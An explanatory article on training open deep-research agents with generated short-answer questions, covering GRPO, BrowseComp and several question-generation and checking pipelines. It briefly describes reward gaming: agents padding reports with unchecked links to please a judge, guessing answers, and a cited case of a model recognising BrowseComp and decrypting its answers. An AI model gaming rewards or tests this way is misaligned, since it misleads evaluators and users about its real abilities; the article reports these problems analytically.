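# Training deep-research agents on synthetic questions with short, checkable answers

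## Why train a report writer on questions with one-line answers

A deep-research agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that searches and reads the web over many steps, then writes an answer or a report. A user might ask it to compare smartphone use across ten countries and, some minutes later, get back several pages with links to sources. OpenAI released one of the first such agents, called deep research, in February 2025. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes an early version of its o3 model that searches, clicks, scrolls, reads web pages, images and PDFs, and writes small Python programs when a question needs a calculation or a graph. The agent plans many steps and backtracks or changes direction in response to what it finds, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing deep research*. One complete attempt, including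 all its reasoning, searches, reading and final text, is called a trajectory.

Many research groups then set out to build open versions, and in 2025 most of them settled on a training method in which the agent practises on something other than reports. They had software generate large numbers of short-answer questions, meaning questions whose whole correct answer is one name, date or number. Here is an invented specimen:

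> In what year did the museum open whose founder, a retired ship's doctor, bought its building from a bankrupt ropeworks?

A question with a one-line answer can still take many steps to research. Suppose a question asks what year a museum opened, but describes the museum's founder and the history of its building instead of naming it. The agent might look for ropeworks that went bankrupt in port towns, check what became of the buildings, find that one now holds a small maritime museum, and confirm that a ship's doctor founded it, before looking up the opening year, 1931. A program can check that answer instantly. The hope was that an agent that became good at answering such questions would also write good long reports.

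### Why a report is hard to reward

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program gives the attempt a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model slightly so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This takes a great many attempts, each of which must be scored.

For a report it is unclear where that score should come from. Suppose the request is "How have small maritime museums survived the decline of the ports around them?" There is no reference answer. One historian might follow the money and another the volunteers, and the two could turn in excellent reports with hardly a sentence in common. An expert could read both and mark them, but the arithmetic is unkind. If a single training step takes 64 requests with 8 attempts at each, that makes 512 reports. At an hour to read a report and check its sources, one step costs 512 hours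 of expert time, and a training run can have hundreds of steps. (The numbers are made up, but they are not outlandish.)

So a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, usually does the marking. It costs far less than an expert, but it makes mistakes. Random mistakes do limited harm because they roughly average out over thousands of attempts. Consistent bias does more harm, because training reinforces whatever scores well. If the judge gives slightly higher marks to reports with more links, and never opens the links, training will push the agent to add more of them, whether or not the linked pages support the text. This can happen without any intent on the agent's part. In its safety testing of deep research, OpenAI had to adapt several existing evaluations because the answers were longer, more nuanced and harder to grade at scale.

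The usual remedy is a rubric, a list of criteria written for one question that a judge model uses to score a response. For the request about maritime museums, a rubric might give 3 points for naming at least two sources of income with figures, 2 for distinguishing town-owned museums from private ones, and 1 for discussing a museum that closed. A report that includes the income figures and the closure but lumps all the museums together scores 4 out of 6, or 0.67. This replaces one vague judgement with several narrow ones, each of which the judge model is less likely to get wrong. But a person or model has to write a new rubric for every question, and has to know the subject well enough to say in advance what a good report would contain. A report also earns nothing for an important finding that the rubric's author didn't anticipate.

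### Learning from ones and zeros

Short-answer questions avoid most of this trouble. The exact-match reward is 1 if the final answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A judge model often makes the comparison, because a plain string comparison would reject "it opened its doors in the spring of 1931" when the reference answer is "1931". Deciding whether two dates agree is still much easier than deciding whether a report is good.

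The reference answer can be wrong. When OpenAI tested deep research on PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people, it found that the test overstated how often the agent fabricated answers, partly because some reference answers were out of date. For example, the agent could correctly list more of a well-known person's children than the reference answer did. In training, an exact-match reward would have penalized that correct answer. Question writers therefore prefer facts that don't change, such as the year a museum opened.

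Turning ones and zeros into changes in the model takes one more step. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO scores each attempt against other attempts at the same question. The model makes $G$ attempts, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and attempt $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

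where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. Training then makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely, and pushes harder the larger the number. Some older methods train a second network to predict what reward an attempt should expect. GRPO uses the average of the group for this purpose, which saves memory and computing time.

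Suppose the agent tries the museum question 8 times and answers 1931 once. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.3307$. The correct attempt gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.125)/0.3307 \approx 2.65$. Each of the seven wrong attempts gets $(0 - 0.125)/0.3307 \approx -0.38$. Advantages within a group always sum to zero, and here seven small penalties cancel one large bonus. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$ arrives at 2.47 and −0.35, which changes nothing of substance.)

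Rare successes are therefore reinforced most strongly. With 4 correct attempts out of 8, the advantages are 1 and −1. With 7 correct, each success gets only 0.38, and the lone failure gets −2.65. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is always zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is why builders of training sets care about difficulty. The pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that are correct, has to be above 0 and below 1 for the model being trained, and a question that suits a strong model may be useless for a weak one.

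The formula has no term for how the agent reached its answer. An agent that finds the museum, confirms the founder and reads the date on the museum's website earns 2.65, and it would earn the same by correctly guessing a year in the 1930s.

### BrowseComp

The best-known collection of questions of this kind is a test, and OpenAI built it to measure agents. The company published BrowseComp in April 2025. InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* describes how human writers produced its 1,266 questions. They worked backwards. Each began with a fact and then built a question around it that made the fact hard to find but easy to verify, typically by combining several characteristics that each leave a large field to search. The museum question has the same shape: plenty of museums had doctors among their founders, plenty of ropeworks went bankrupt,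 and there are few places where the two meet. (Software that generates training questions in bulk uses much the same trick.)

Every answer had to be short, indisputable and unlikely to change over time. The writers also had to show that each question was hard. They confirmed that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), o1 and an early version of OpenAI's deep research all failed on it. They also ran five Google searches to make sure the answer did not appear on the first page of results. They aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes, though this sounds more like a target than a check. OpenAI needed questions this hard because GPT-4o with browsing had already more or less solved SimpleQA, an existing benchmark of basic fact retrieval.

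Deep research solved about half of the questions, far more than any other OpenAI model in the comparison. But the writers had kept only questions that an early version of the same agent had failed to solve, so this score doesn't measure the agent's success rate on hard questions in general.

By September 2026, scores had risen from about half to about nine tenths. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its flagship model of that month, lists 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, each at its best-scoring effort setting. Higher published scores come from several agents working at once. In July, OpenAI had claimed 92.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Steel.dev, a site that keeps a leaderboard of published results, attributes to four copies of the model working in parallel. The same leaderboard lists Claude Mythos 5 at 93.3% with several agents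 and 88.0% with one.

Open models are not far behind. Steel.dev lists 91.2% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and 84.0% for AREX-2, a far smaller model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, though both scores were measured by the models' developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced newer models, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September scores may already be out of date.

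Scores this high call for some caution, partly because they depend on how much work the developer lets the agent do. Claude Opus 5 reached its 90.8% with a budget of ten million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The questions have also been public for a long time. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) warns that answers leak onto the web through papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, which can turn up in an agent's search results. It also reports cases where the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers.

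According to InfoQ, OpenAI concedes that BrowseComp does not address every aspect of real users' queries, and likens it to programming contests, which are "an incomplete but useful benchmark for coding agents". Two of the gaps come from the rules for writing the questions, which require each to have one short, indisputable answer. As a result, BrowseComp doesn't test long writing or the handling of ambiguous requests, such as a question about "small museums" from a user who may not have decided what counts as small.

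OpenAI's comparison between BrowseComp and programming contests is about measuring agents. It doesn't by itself justify training them mainly on such questions, as the open projects needed it to. Contest results are a fair guide to ability among people who learned to program in the usual way, by writing all sorts of software. Someone who practised only contest problems might climb the rankings and still write code that no colleague could maintain. Likewise, BrowseComp may rank agents well when their training had broader aims, but less well when they were trained on questions in its style.

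### Two claims in one bet

That argument contains two claims. The first is that training on short-answer questions teaches an agent to search persistently and to combine evidence from several places. The second is that an agent with those skills writes better reports.

Either claim could be true without the other. The claim about search fails if the agent finds easier ways to earn the reward, such as recalling the answer from pretraining or guessing after confirming only one of three clues. The claim about reports fails if poor searching wasn't what limited their quality. An agent might find every relevant page on maritime museums and still write a disorganized list, or present a disputed founding date as settled.

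There is a decent case that training on short-answer questions also improves reports. A report contains many small facts, and each one answers a short question, such as when a museum opened or who paid for its new roof. An agent that gives up after two searches will either leave such facts out or invent them. If giving up early is a model's main weakness, practice on short-answer questions ought to improve its reports too. The natural way to find out whether this transfer (improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another) happens, and how large it is, is to grade the same model's reports before and after the training. A higher BrowseComp score is evidence only that the model has become better at searching.

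OpenAI's deep research did well on BrowseComp and also writes long reports, but this doesn't prove that training on short-answer questions teaches report writing, because its training was broader than that of the open projects. OpenAI's system card says the training tasks ranged from objective ones with ground-truth answers to more open-ended ones with rubrics. A chain-of-thought model, which reasons in writing before it gives a mark, graded both kinds. According to OpenAI, the agent learned from this mixture both to find specific pieces of information and to write comprehensive reports.

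A project that trains only on short-answer questions therefore leaves out one of the two kinds of task used to train deep research. The system card doesn't give their proportions or separate their effects, so the rubric tasks may have supplied most of the skill at writing reports or only refined it at the end. Either way, the success of deep research doesn't show that short-answer questions are enough on their own.

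OpenAI published the system card on 25 February 2025, before BrowseComp, so it was already public that the training also used open-ended tasks. So many projects probably left these tasks out because they take more work. Software can generate thousands of short-answer questions with the answers attached, while open-ended tasks need criteria written for every question and a judge model, which makes errors.

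## Writing a hard question backwards from its answer

Software that generates training questions starts with a fact and works backwards to a question, as BrowseComp's human writers did, because it is far easier to hide a known answer than to find an unknown one. For example, a program given a museum's web page only has to describe the museum without naming it, but the agent answering the question has to search the whole web to identify it.

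The methods differ mainly in where the facts come from and how the program keeps the agent from looking up the answer directly. An example with an invented museum illustrates what they have in common.

### One museum, five clues

The Skelhaven Museum (like everyone and everything else in this example, it doesn't exist) opened in 1926 in the former customs house of Skelhaven, a port on the North Sea. Its first curator was a naturalist, Marten Voss, whose sister Ilse fenced at the 1928 Olympics. From these facts a program could write:

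> Which museum opened in the 1920s in a former customs house in a North Sea port, and had as its first curator a naturalist whose sibling competed at the Olympics?

The table gives the number of museums that remain after each clue, first for the question as written and then for two versions in which one clue is vaguer. The counts are invented too.

| Clue | As written | "Scientist" for "naturalist" | "Between the wars" for "in the 1920s" |
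|---|---|---|---|
| Opening date | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,500 |
| Former customs house | 60 | 60 | 130 |
| North Sea port | 12 | 12 | 26 |
| First curator's profession | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Curator's sibling at the Olympics | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The question already leaves out the town's name. If it included "Skelhaven", the agent could search for museums there, find the one in the customs house and answer without finding anything about Marten Voss. Omitting the name is an example of what researchers call obfuscation, which means replacing a name, date or number with a vaguer description so that nobody can search for it directly.

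Changing "naturalist" to "scientist" gives the agent seven museums to check instead of four, and still only one of them fits. Changing "in the 1920s" to "between the wars" means a second museum also fits every clue. An agent that answers with the second museum is correct but gets a reward of 0. A generator can therefore make a clue vaguer only if the question still has one correct answer.

Questions get harder with vaguer clues and with more hops. A hop is a link between two facts that the agent must find to reach the answer. The Olympic clue is one hop further from the museum than the clue about the curator's profession, because the agent has to identify Voss before it can look for his sister. Errors compound along a chain of hops. If an agent gets each hop right 80% of the time (a made-up figure), it completes a three-hop chain about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$) and a nine-hop chain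 about 13% of the time.

The museum question is also hard because no single clue identifies the museum, so the agent has to collect candidates with one clue and eliminate them with the others. Which clue it starts with matters a great deal. The narrowest of the five is that the first curator had an Olympian for a sibling, which is true of perhaps 30 museums worldwide. But no web page lists those museums, so the clue is nearly useless for finding candidates, though excellent for confirming one. "Former customs house" is broader, but someone may well have compiled a list of converted customs houses that the agent could start from.

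A two-hop question can be much harder than a ten-hop one if the agent doesn't know where to begin and every hop in the longer chain gives the agent the next thing to search for.

### Walking through a graph

Several methods get their facts from a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities (people, places, institutions) and whose links are relations between them. For example, a link labelled "first curator" would run from the Skelhaven Museum to Marten Voss, and one labelled "sibling" from him to Ilse. A random walk starts at one node, follows a link to the next, and repeats.

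In *DeepDive*, Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025) took random walks of five to nine steps through two public graphs: KILT, which draws on Wikipedia, and AMiner, which covers academic researchers and their papers. At each step their program considered only nodes with four to eight outgoing links. Nodes with many more links tend to be popular enough for a model to guess, and nodes with fewer give the walk too few ways to continue. A language model then chose the candidate that best fitted the path, so the walk was not purely random.

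The program next attached the known attributes of every node on the path, such as dates and locations, and picked one attribute of the last node as the answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote the question, blurring details along the whole path, for example by widening exact dates into ranges. This produced 3,250 question-answer pairs. A walk from the museum to Ilse Voss might produce a question about her fencing club, with the museum as a clue near the start.

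Much of the difficulty comes from the long path, but Lu and colleagues found that it wasn't enough. Questions built from the sequence of nodes alone resembled those in HotpotQA, an older collection of questions that an agent can often answer by searching for a few clearly named things. This is why they added the attributes and the blurring. Even with these additions, they concede that the hardest questions their methods can produce are much easier than those in BrowseComp.

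In one of those methods, human annotators worked with OpenAI's o3 model. They chose websites rich in facts, picked entities from them, and built questions in conversation with the model. The model then tried to answer each question, and the annotators discarded those where it failed or where several answers seemed plausible. They also timed the model's attempts as a rough measure of difficulty. They ended up with 2,997 questions in English and 275 in Chinese. This method takes far less labour than writing every question by hand, but much more than generating them automatically.

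Another weakness of a chain is that the order of its steps is fixed in advance. *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, divides search questions into three levels. One search, or the model's memory, is enough to answer a first-level question. A second-level question may take many steps, but they follow a clear order. At the third level, which WebSailor targets, the clues are entangled and no order of steps is given.

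Its program begins with a rare entity from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. It searches the web for information about that entity, extracts related entities from the pages, and gathers information about those too. It then chooses at random, with fixed odds, whether to move on to one of the new entities or go back to an earlier one. Going back keeps the graph from becoming a single chain. After enough rounds the graph has branches and loops, so two people who both lead to the museum may also lead to each other. The program stops at a preset number of links, cuts out a smaller piece of the graph (a subgraph), and has a language model write a question and answer about it.

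One graph yields many pieces. A graph with 30 links has 142,506 possible sets of 5 links, and one with 60 links has about 5.5 million, 38 times as many. Most of these sets aren't connected and would make no sensible question, but enough are connected to make the supply unlimited in practice. Alibaba's next version, *WebSailor-V2* (2025), uses graphs so dense that listing every piece of a given size is infeasible, so it samples pieces with random walks. It also identifies nodes with different structural roles, so that the questions cover different positions in the graph.

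Li and colleagues blur the details heavily. An exact date becomes "in the early 2010s", a founder's name becomes an initial, and a company's market share becomes "less than 1%". They report that o3 needed up to 40 tool calls (single searches or page visits) on some questions, and that people could not solve the example questions within two hours.

The paper's two printed examples suggest another reason why people struggled. One asks for a scientific chronology whose last year is also the year in which an early Christian hymn writer died. The answer is a tree-ring record covering the years 300 to 450. Only that final year connects the hymn writer to the tree rings, and it's hard to imagine anybody wanting to know this. The other asks for a piece of music closely associated with a South American capital, with a melody by a musician who trained in western Colombia. The printed answer is "the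 Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris. That looks like a mistake, and if it is, no amount of searching would have helped.

More recent projects take the graph from different sources. *OpenSeeker* (2026) follows the hyperlinks between web pages, extracts the main entities from a cluster of linked pages, and obfuscates first the entities and then the wording of the finished question.

### Fixing the logic before the wording

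A language model asked to turn a tangled graph into one English question may misread which fact depends on which, and then the question no longer matches its answer. *WebShaper* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), also from Alibaba, instead specifies the question's logical structure first, then collects facts to fit it, and writes the English last.

Their basic unit is a set of entities that stand in some relation to other entities. If $R$ is a relation, stored as a set of pairs, and $V$ is a set of entities, then

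$$R(V) = \{u \mid \text{there is some } v \in V \text{ with } (u,v) \in R \text{ or } (v,u) \in R\}$$

So if $R$ pairs museums with their opening years, $R(\{1926\})$ is the set of all museums that opened in 1926. Two operations build bigger questions out of these sets. A union covers uncertainty, for instance about the exact year, and an intersection requires several conditions to hold at once. The museum question becomes

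$$T = R_{\text{opened}}(\{1920,\dots,1929\}) \cap R_{\text{housed in}}(B) \cap R_{\text{located in}}(P) \cap R_{\text{first curator}}(C)$$

$$C = R_{\text{profession}}(\{\text{naturalist}\}) \cap R_{\text{sibling}}(O)$$

where $B$ is the set of former customs houses, $P$ the North Sea ports and $O$ the people who have competed at the Olympics. The set $C$ is a small question inside the larger one, and the agent has to make progress on both.

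The notation can look like a lot of apparatus for a sentence about a museum, but it settles things that English leaves open. Suppose the clue mentioned any curator rather than the first. "A museum that has had a naturalist and an Olympian's sibling as curators" could mean one person or two. In symbols, $R(S_1 \cap S_2)$ requires a single curator who was both, while $R(S_1) \cap R(S_2)$ also admits museums where two different people meet the conditions. The second set can be much larger. (Unions cause no such trouble, because $R(S_1) \cup R(S_2)$ always equals $R(S_1 \cup S_2)$. WebShaper uses this fact to store a whole decade as a single value.)

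The program took random walks through a downloaded copy of Wikipedia and had a model write simple questions from the articles it passed. An existing agent tried each question five times, and the program kept about 18,000 seed questions that the agent answered correctly at least once. A second agent, the Expander, then made each seed harder in stages. At each stage, it replaced a fact stated in the question with a smaller question that had that fact as its answer, so the answer to the whole question stayed the same. For example, the Expander might replace "Skelhaven" with "the port where a certain polar expedition wintered in 1911".

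The question grows one layer at a time. Once a smaller question has replaced "Skelhaven", the next round works on the facts stated in that smaller question. Tao and colleagues chose this order to avoid two faults they find in other methods. Adding facts at random can produce redundancy, as when "Skelhaven" becomes "Skelhaven, a port on the North Sea", which is longer but no harder. Adding them in a chain can leave a shortcut, where one stated fact connects directly to the answer. An agent told that the museum opened on 4 May 1926 could search for that date and ignore the curator and his sister.

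This structure controls only what the question reveals. A local-history page about the Voss family might mention the naturalist, the fencer and the customs house in one paragraph, and an agent that found it would skip most of the planned steps.

The notation also doesn't prevent slips or guarantee a single answer. In the paper's worked example, the English question asks for footballers "born in 90s" who played in the 2004–05 season for an East German club founded in 1966. The formula beside it gives the club's founding year as 1996 and the players' birth years as 1900 to 1999. A player born in the 1990s would have been 15 at most that season. The answer is also a list of several players. A set can have any number of members, but a question for training with an exact-match reward needs a set with exactly one.

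### Taking clues out and putting facts in

In *WebExplorer*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) consider explicit graphs an unnecessary complication. They give a language model the name of something from Wikipedia and three example questions from BrowseComp, then let it search and read until it decides it has enough material for a question. The model does informally what the graph builders program step by step. Its first questions draw on several websites but are still rather easy. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, answered 86.6% of them correctly.

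The questions contained too many useful clues. One describes a match with a record World Cup attendance, whose referee later chaired a club that beat Manchester United in an FA Cup final. It asks in which minute the final's winning goal was scored and mentions that the scorer died at 44. Any of these details can serve as a search query.

So the model rewrites each question five times, with instructions to remove prominent clues, blur specific details and describe things less directly. The rewritten football question replaces Manchester United with "a First Division giant" and omits the age at death and the attendance record. It is under 80 words, down from about 110, and the answer is still the 83rd minute.

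Besides removing details, the model adds new ones. The rewritten question mentions a monarch's last attendance at a final and a childhood club that rejected the scorer, neither of which appears in the original. The model can keep searching between rounds, and it uses some of what it finds as replacement clues. The finished set has about 40,000 questions. Claude's accuracy fell to 67.1% on these questions, and the average number of tool calls rose from 7.9 to 9.9. Its accuracy was still far above the 12.2% it scored on BrowseComp.

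ASearcher, a system that Gao and colleagues published in 2025, works in the other direction, starting from a simple question and repeatedly injecting new facts and sometimes blurring details. "When did the Skelhaven Museum open?" might become "When did the museum open whose first curator was Marten Voss?" Another injection could replace Voss's name with a fact about him, such as that he described a certain species of sandhopper, and a blurring step could change the sandhopper to "a small crustacean". Each injection tends to add a hop, and each blurring step adds candidates to check at one point on the path.

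Liu and colleagues say that questions grown by injection become long and unnatural. They were presenting a rival method, and their own question is also worded unnaturally, calling Portsmouth "a centuries-old Royal Naval stronghold". Their criticism still has some merit, because injection gives a program no obvious point at which to stop.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *OffSeeker*, that ASearcher and DeepDive both rely mainly on offline copies of Wikipedia. An agent trained on questions made this way will mostly look for the kind of facts encyclopedias record. Their own program starts with a list of ordinary nouns, searches the web for each, and extracts obscure entities from the pages it finds. It then builds a graph around those entities, writes questions from the graph, and removes overly specific clues. In effect, it combines WebSailor's graph with WebExplorer's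 pruning. It has produced 66,000 questions, all public.

### Working from a collection of documents

A company's agent may search internal documents instead of the web. The software company Databricks built the agent in *KARL* (2026) for this purpose. Its only tool is vector search, which returns passages close in meaning to a query even when they share few words with it.

KARL generates short-answer questions from about 100,000 documents in BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp that replaces the live web with a fixed set of documents. The question-writing agent starts with ten documents from this set and four example questions. It searches for up to 60 steps and then proposes eight questions with answers. Starting from documents increased the share of the collection that the questions drew on by 25%. After filtering, 1,218 questions remained from the first round and 1,336 from the second.

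The same model writes the questions and trains on them. After the first round of training, the improved agent wrote the second batch. This makes sense because an agent can only combine facts it has found, and a better searcher should find facts that are further apart. It also means that a weak agent writes its own early training questions. The BrowseComp-style examples encourage questions whose clues identify the answer only in combination. Many documents match some of the conditions, and the solver has to find the one entity that meets them all.

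Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, from Microsoft Research and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also use a fixed collection, but the model that writes their questions doesn't search it. The program picks one document, retrieves others on similar subjects, and hands the whole bundle to the model. The model must follow one of five templates:

| Template | What the question asks for | How it might look for the invented museum |
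|---|---|---|
| Bridge | an attribute of an unnamed entity | the architect of the building that Voss's museum occupies |
| Intersection | the one entity that meets conditions from different documents | the museum itself, from its building and its curator |
| Filtered count | the size of a set | how many of its first five curators were naturalists |
| Comparison | which of two disguised entities ranks higher or came first | which of two customs-house museums opened earlier |
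| Reverse lookup | the creator or source of something described | who assembled the museum's collection of seabird eggs |

Each question must describe at least one detail vaguely, and its answer must depend on at least two documents that no other document could replace. One resulting question asks where a Filipino Olympian beat a Nepali boxer. It identifies the Filipino only by an earlier fight, in which a Thai former world champion knocked him out. The answer is the Jakarta Expo Boxing Hall.

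Requiring two documents doesn't always prevent the agent from finding the answer with one search. The paper describes five successful attempts by the trained agent and identifies the step in each that contributed most to the answer. In two of them, that step was the first search, for which the agent had pasted in the text of the question. In one of those two, a result snippet revealed the answer before the agent had opened a page. Five examples are too few to estimate how often this happens, but vector search probably makes it more common. Replacing "Skelhaven" with "a North Sea port" defeats a search for matching words, but vector search looks for similar meaning and may still rank the right page near the top.

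### Measuring difficulty

Liu and colleagues ran Claude 4 Sonnet on questions from several of these projects. The table shows their results alongside Zhou and colleagues' counts of the questions each project has made public.

| Questions from | Public questions | Average tool calls | Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor | 20 | 8.2 | 35.0% |
| ASearcher | 35,000 | 6.5 | 62.0% |
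| WebExplorer, after rewriting | 100 | 9.9 | 67.1% |
| WebShaper | 500 | 8.4 | 67.4% |

Tool calls and accuracy rank the question sets' difficulty differently. Claude makes the most tool calls on WebExplorer's questions but answers two thirds of them correctly. It makes fewer calls on ASearcher's questions and gets slightly more of them wrong. The number of calls mostly reflects how long the search takes, while accuracy also depends on how easily the agent settles on the wrong candidate.

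Accuracy is also an unreliable measure of difficulty because models score low on broken questions as well as hard ones. Claude's 35.0% on WebSailor's questions is the lowest figure by a wide margin, but Li and colleagues say that other models score low on these questions partly because the answers aren't unique. They guarantee that the reference answer satisfies every clue, but can't guarantee that it is the only answer that does. The "between the wars" column of the museum table shows this problem. The sample may also be tiny. If the test used only the 20 public questions, 35.0% means seven correct answers, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 57%.

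In WebSailor's own tests, o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, answered 47.3% of the project's questions and 26.3% of BrowseComp's. This comparison makes BrowseComp look somewhat harder than it is, because its writers had already removed questions that existing models could solve. It's still fair to conclude that the generated questions were generally easier than human-written ones, and that some unknown share of their apparent difficulty came from errors.

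### What an agent can practise on them

The designs should encourage somewhat different habits. DeepDive's long walks reward an agent for tracking intermediate results and persisting through many steps. WebSailor's tangled graphs and KARL's examples require keeping several candidates in mind and testing each against all the clues. WebShaper's nested questions reward breaking a problem into parts and solving the inner part first when that is easier. WebExplorer's questions require the agent to guess what a vague phrase might refer to, test the guess, and drop it if it fails. ASearcher's questions train it to work out what one description after another refers to, and TRACE's comparison and counting templates require it to finish gathering facts before it answers.

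All of these are useful in research. Someone writing about small maritime museums also has to work out which museum a vague sentence in an old guidebook refers to, and check the guess against a second source. Obfuscation imitates that problem reasonably well.

Obfuscation creates only one kind of uncertainty, however. *WebSailor-V2* describes the skills that obfuscation exercises as a subset of what a very capable web agent needs, and adds other kinds of uncertainty to its questions. The vagueness of an obfuscated question is also artificial in that the program knew the exact fact and hid it, whereas there may be no exact fact behind a user's vague request.

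All these methods also treat the facts they start from as settled. Suppose a guidebook gives 1924 as the year the Skelhaven Museum opened, and the town archive gives 1926. A generator given only the archive will mark 1924 as wrong. A generator given both will probably drop the question, since it has no single correct answer. A good report would give both dates and explain which is more credible. The agent gets no practice at doing this, or at reporting that nobody knows the answer because the records were lost.

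Questions about causes and significance are missing for the same reason. A walk through a graph can't produce "why did the museum survive when the port closed?", because no node contains the answer. Questions answered by long lists are a partial exception. WebShaper's notation handles them easily, as its footballers example shows, but a reward that compares one name with another is poorly suited to a question with forty correct answers.

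The agent also never has to decide what matters. Every clue in a generated question helps identify the answer, and the search ends once a single candidate satisfies them all. A request for a report, by contrast, includes some irrelevant details, omits some essential ones, and doesn't indicate when the agent has read enough.

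## Checking that the answer is unique and the search necessary

Most generated questions aren't good enough to train on. In the first round of *KARL*, Databricks generated 13,882 short-answer questions and kept 1,218, fewer than one in eleven. A generated question may have a wrong answer or several right ones, duplicate a test question, or be too easy or too hard for the model being trained. The table lists six checks, each with a question about the invented Skelhaven Museum that would fail it.

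| Check | A question that fails |
|---|---|
| The reference answer is true | The generator misread a page and recorded the opening year as 1962 instead of 1926 |
| No second answer fits | A museum in another port also matches every clue |
| The model can't answer from memory | The model names the museum without searching |
| A single search doesn't reveal the answer | Pasting the question into the search tool brings up the museum's own page |
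| The test has no equivalent question | A benchmark already asks for the same museum in other words |
| The pass rate is neither 0 nor 1 | All eight attempts find the museum, or none does |

### True answers and second answers

In *TRACE*, Tao and colleagues test a reference answer by having a separate model call derive it again from the question and its source documents. The prompt leaves out the proposed answer, because a model given it might just agree. This check catches errors such as a misread date, but it can't catch mistakes in the documents themselves or a second correct answer, such as another museum, that none of them mentions.

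Facts that are each true can also combine into a false answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a BrowseComp question about a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were different people with the same name.

They found this error while turning BrowseComp into the fixed document collection that KARL later used. OpenAI's o3 model first searched for web pages to support each clue. It failed on 124 of the 1,266 questions, and another 137 dropped out because a program could not download every page. Fourteen students then checked the remaining 1,005, marking the passage that justified each clue. If the support was incomplete, they had to search for at least 20 minutes before giving up. 830 questions passed. Some questions were rejected for reasons other than errors, including 42 that depended on distances in Google Maps, which a set of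 documents can't supply. Thirteen others had ambiguous answers or several valid ones. One asked for the username of a story's author on a forum that credited three usernames.

The finished collection has 100,195 documents. For each question, labels mark the documents that support a clue (about six), those that contain the answer (about three), and those that look relevant but don't help (about 76). Because the collection never changes, researchers can compare agents on equal terms, or remove particular documents and see how the results change.

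The checking took over 400 hours, or about 24 minutes for each of the 1,005 questions. At that rate, checking a training set of 10,000 questions would take about 4,000 hours. The checking also missed some errors. *FineVerify* (2026) presents a method that checks a candidate answer separately against each requirement in the question, and uses it to audit 200 of the 830 questions. Human reviewers confirmed errors in ten, some of which had several answers that the evidence fully supported. The error rate in the audited questions is therefore at least 5%, and may be higher because the reviewers confirmed only errors that the method had flagged. The rate is presumably higher still for generated questions that nobody has read.

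Second answers are the harder problem, and blurring the clues makes them much more likely. Suppose an average of 0.05 other museums fit every clue in a question as specific as the original one about the Skelhaven Museum. If such coincidences are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-0.05}$, or about 5%. Now suppose the generator changes "in the 1920s" to "between the wars", "North Sea port" to "northern European port" and "naturalist" to "scientist". If each change doubles the number of museums that fit, the average rises to 0.4 and the chance of a second answer to $1 - e^{-0.4}$, or about 33%. (These figures are made up, but blurring the opening date alone more than doubled the count in the earlier table.) The second answer goes undetected because the generator has no record of the other museum and its own answer still satisfies every clue.

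Proving that no second answer exists would mean searching the whole web, so *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of questions about recent events, looks only for rival answers that models can find. Four models each try every question eight times with search tools, and people check each answer that differs from the reference against all the clues. If a rival answer passes, they drop the question. *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee uniqueness, but the check targets the rivals that matter most for training. If a second museum also fits the clues but no agent finds it, no agent loses a reward, although a better agent might find it later.

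### Answering from memory

The obvious way to test whether a model can answer from memory is to remove its search tools. LiveBrowseComp did this with recent models on BrowseComp and three other benchmarks, giving each model four attempts at each question and counting the question as solved if any attempt was right. The models solved an average of 38.9% of questions across all the benchmarks. On BrowseComp, scores ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5.

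With search tools, the two models scored 69.8% and 73.0%. So MiniMax could already answer more than half of the questions it solved without searching, while most of DeepSeek's score seemed to come from searching. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because DeepSeek's reasoning mode was off during the closed-book test, and it might have recalled more with it on.

These scores also include some luck. The prompt told models to make their best guess when uncertain, and they had four tries, so a model with a 5% chance of guessing right on each try would score 18.5%. But luck is unlikely to explain a score of 44.5% on questions about obscure names and titles. Leaked answers may account for some of it. LiveBrowseComp argues that broad knowledge from pretraining is enough even where no answers have leaked.

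In another experiment, the models could search BrowseComp-Plus, but the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. The table gives the percentage of questions solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Model | No search tools | Search with supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
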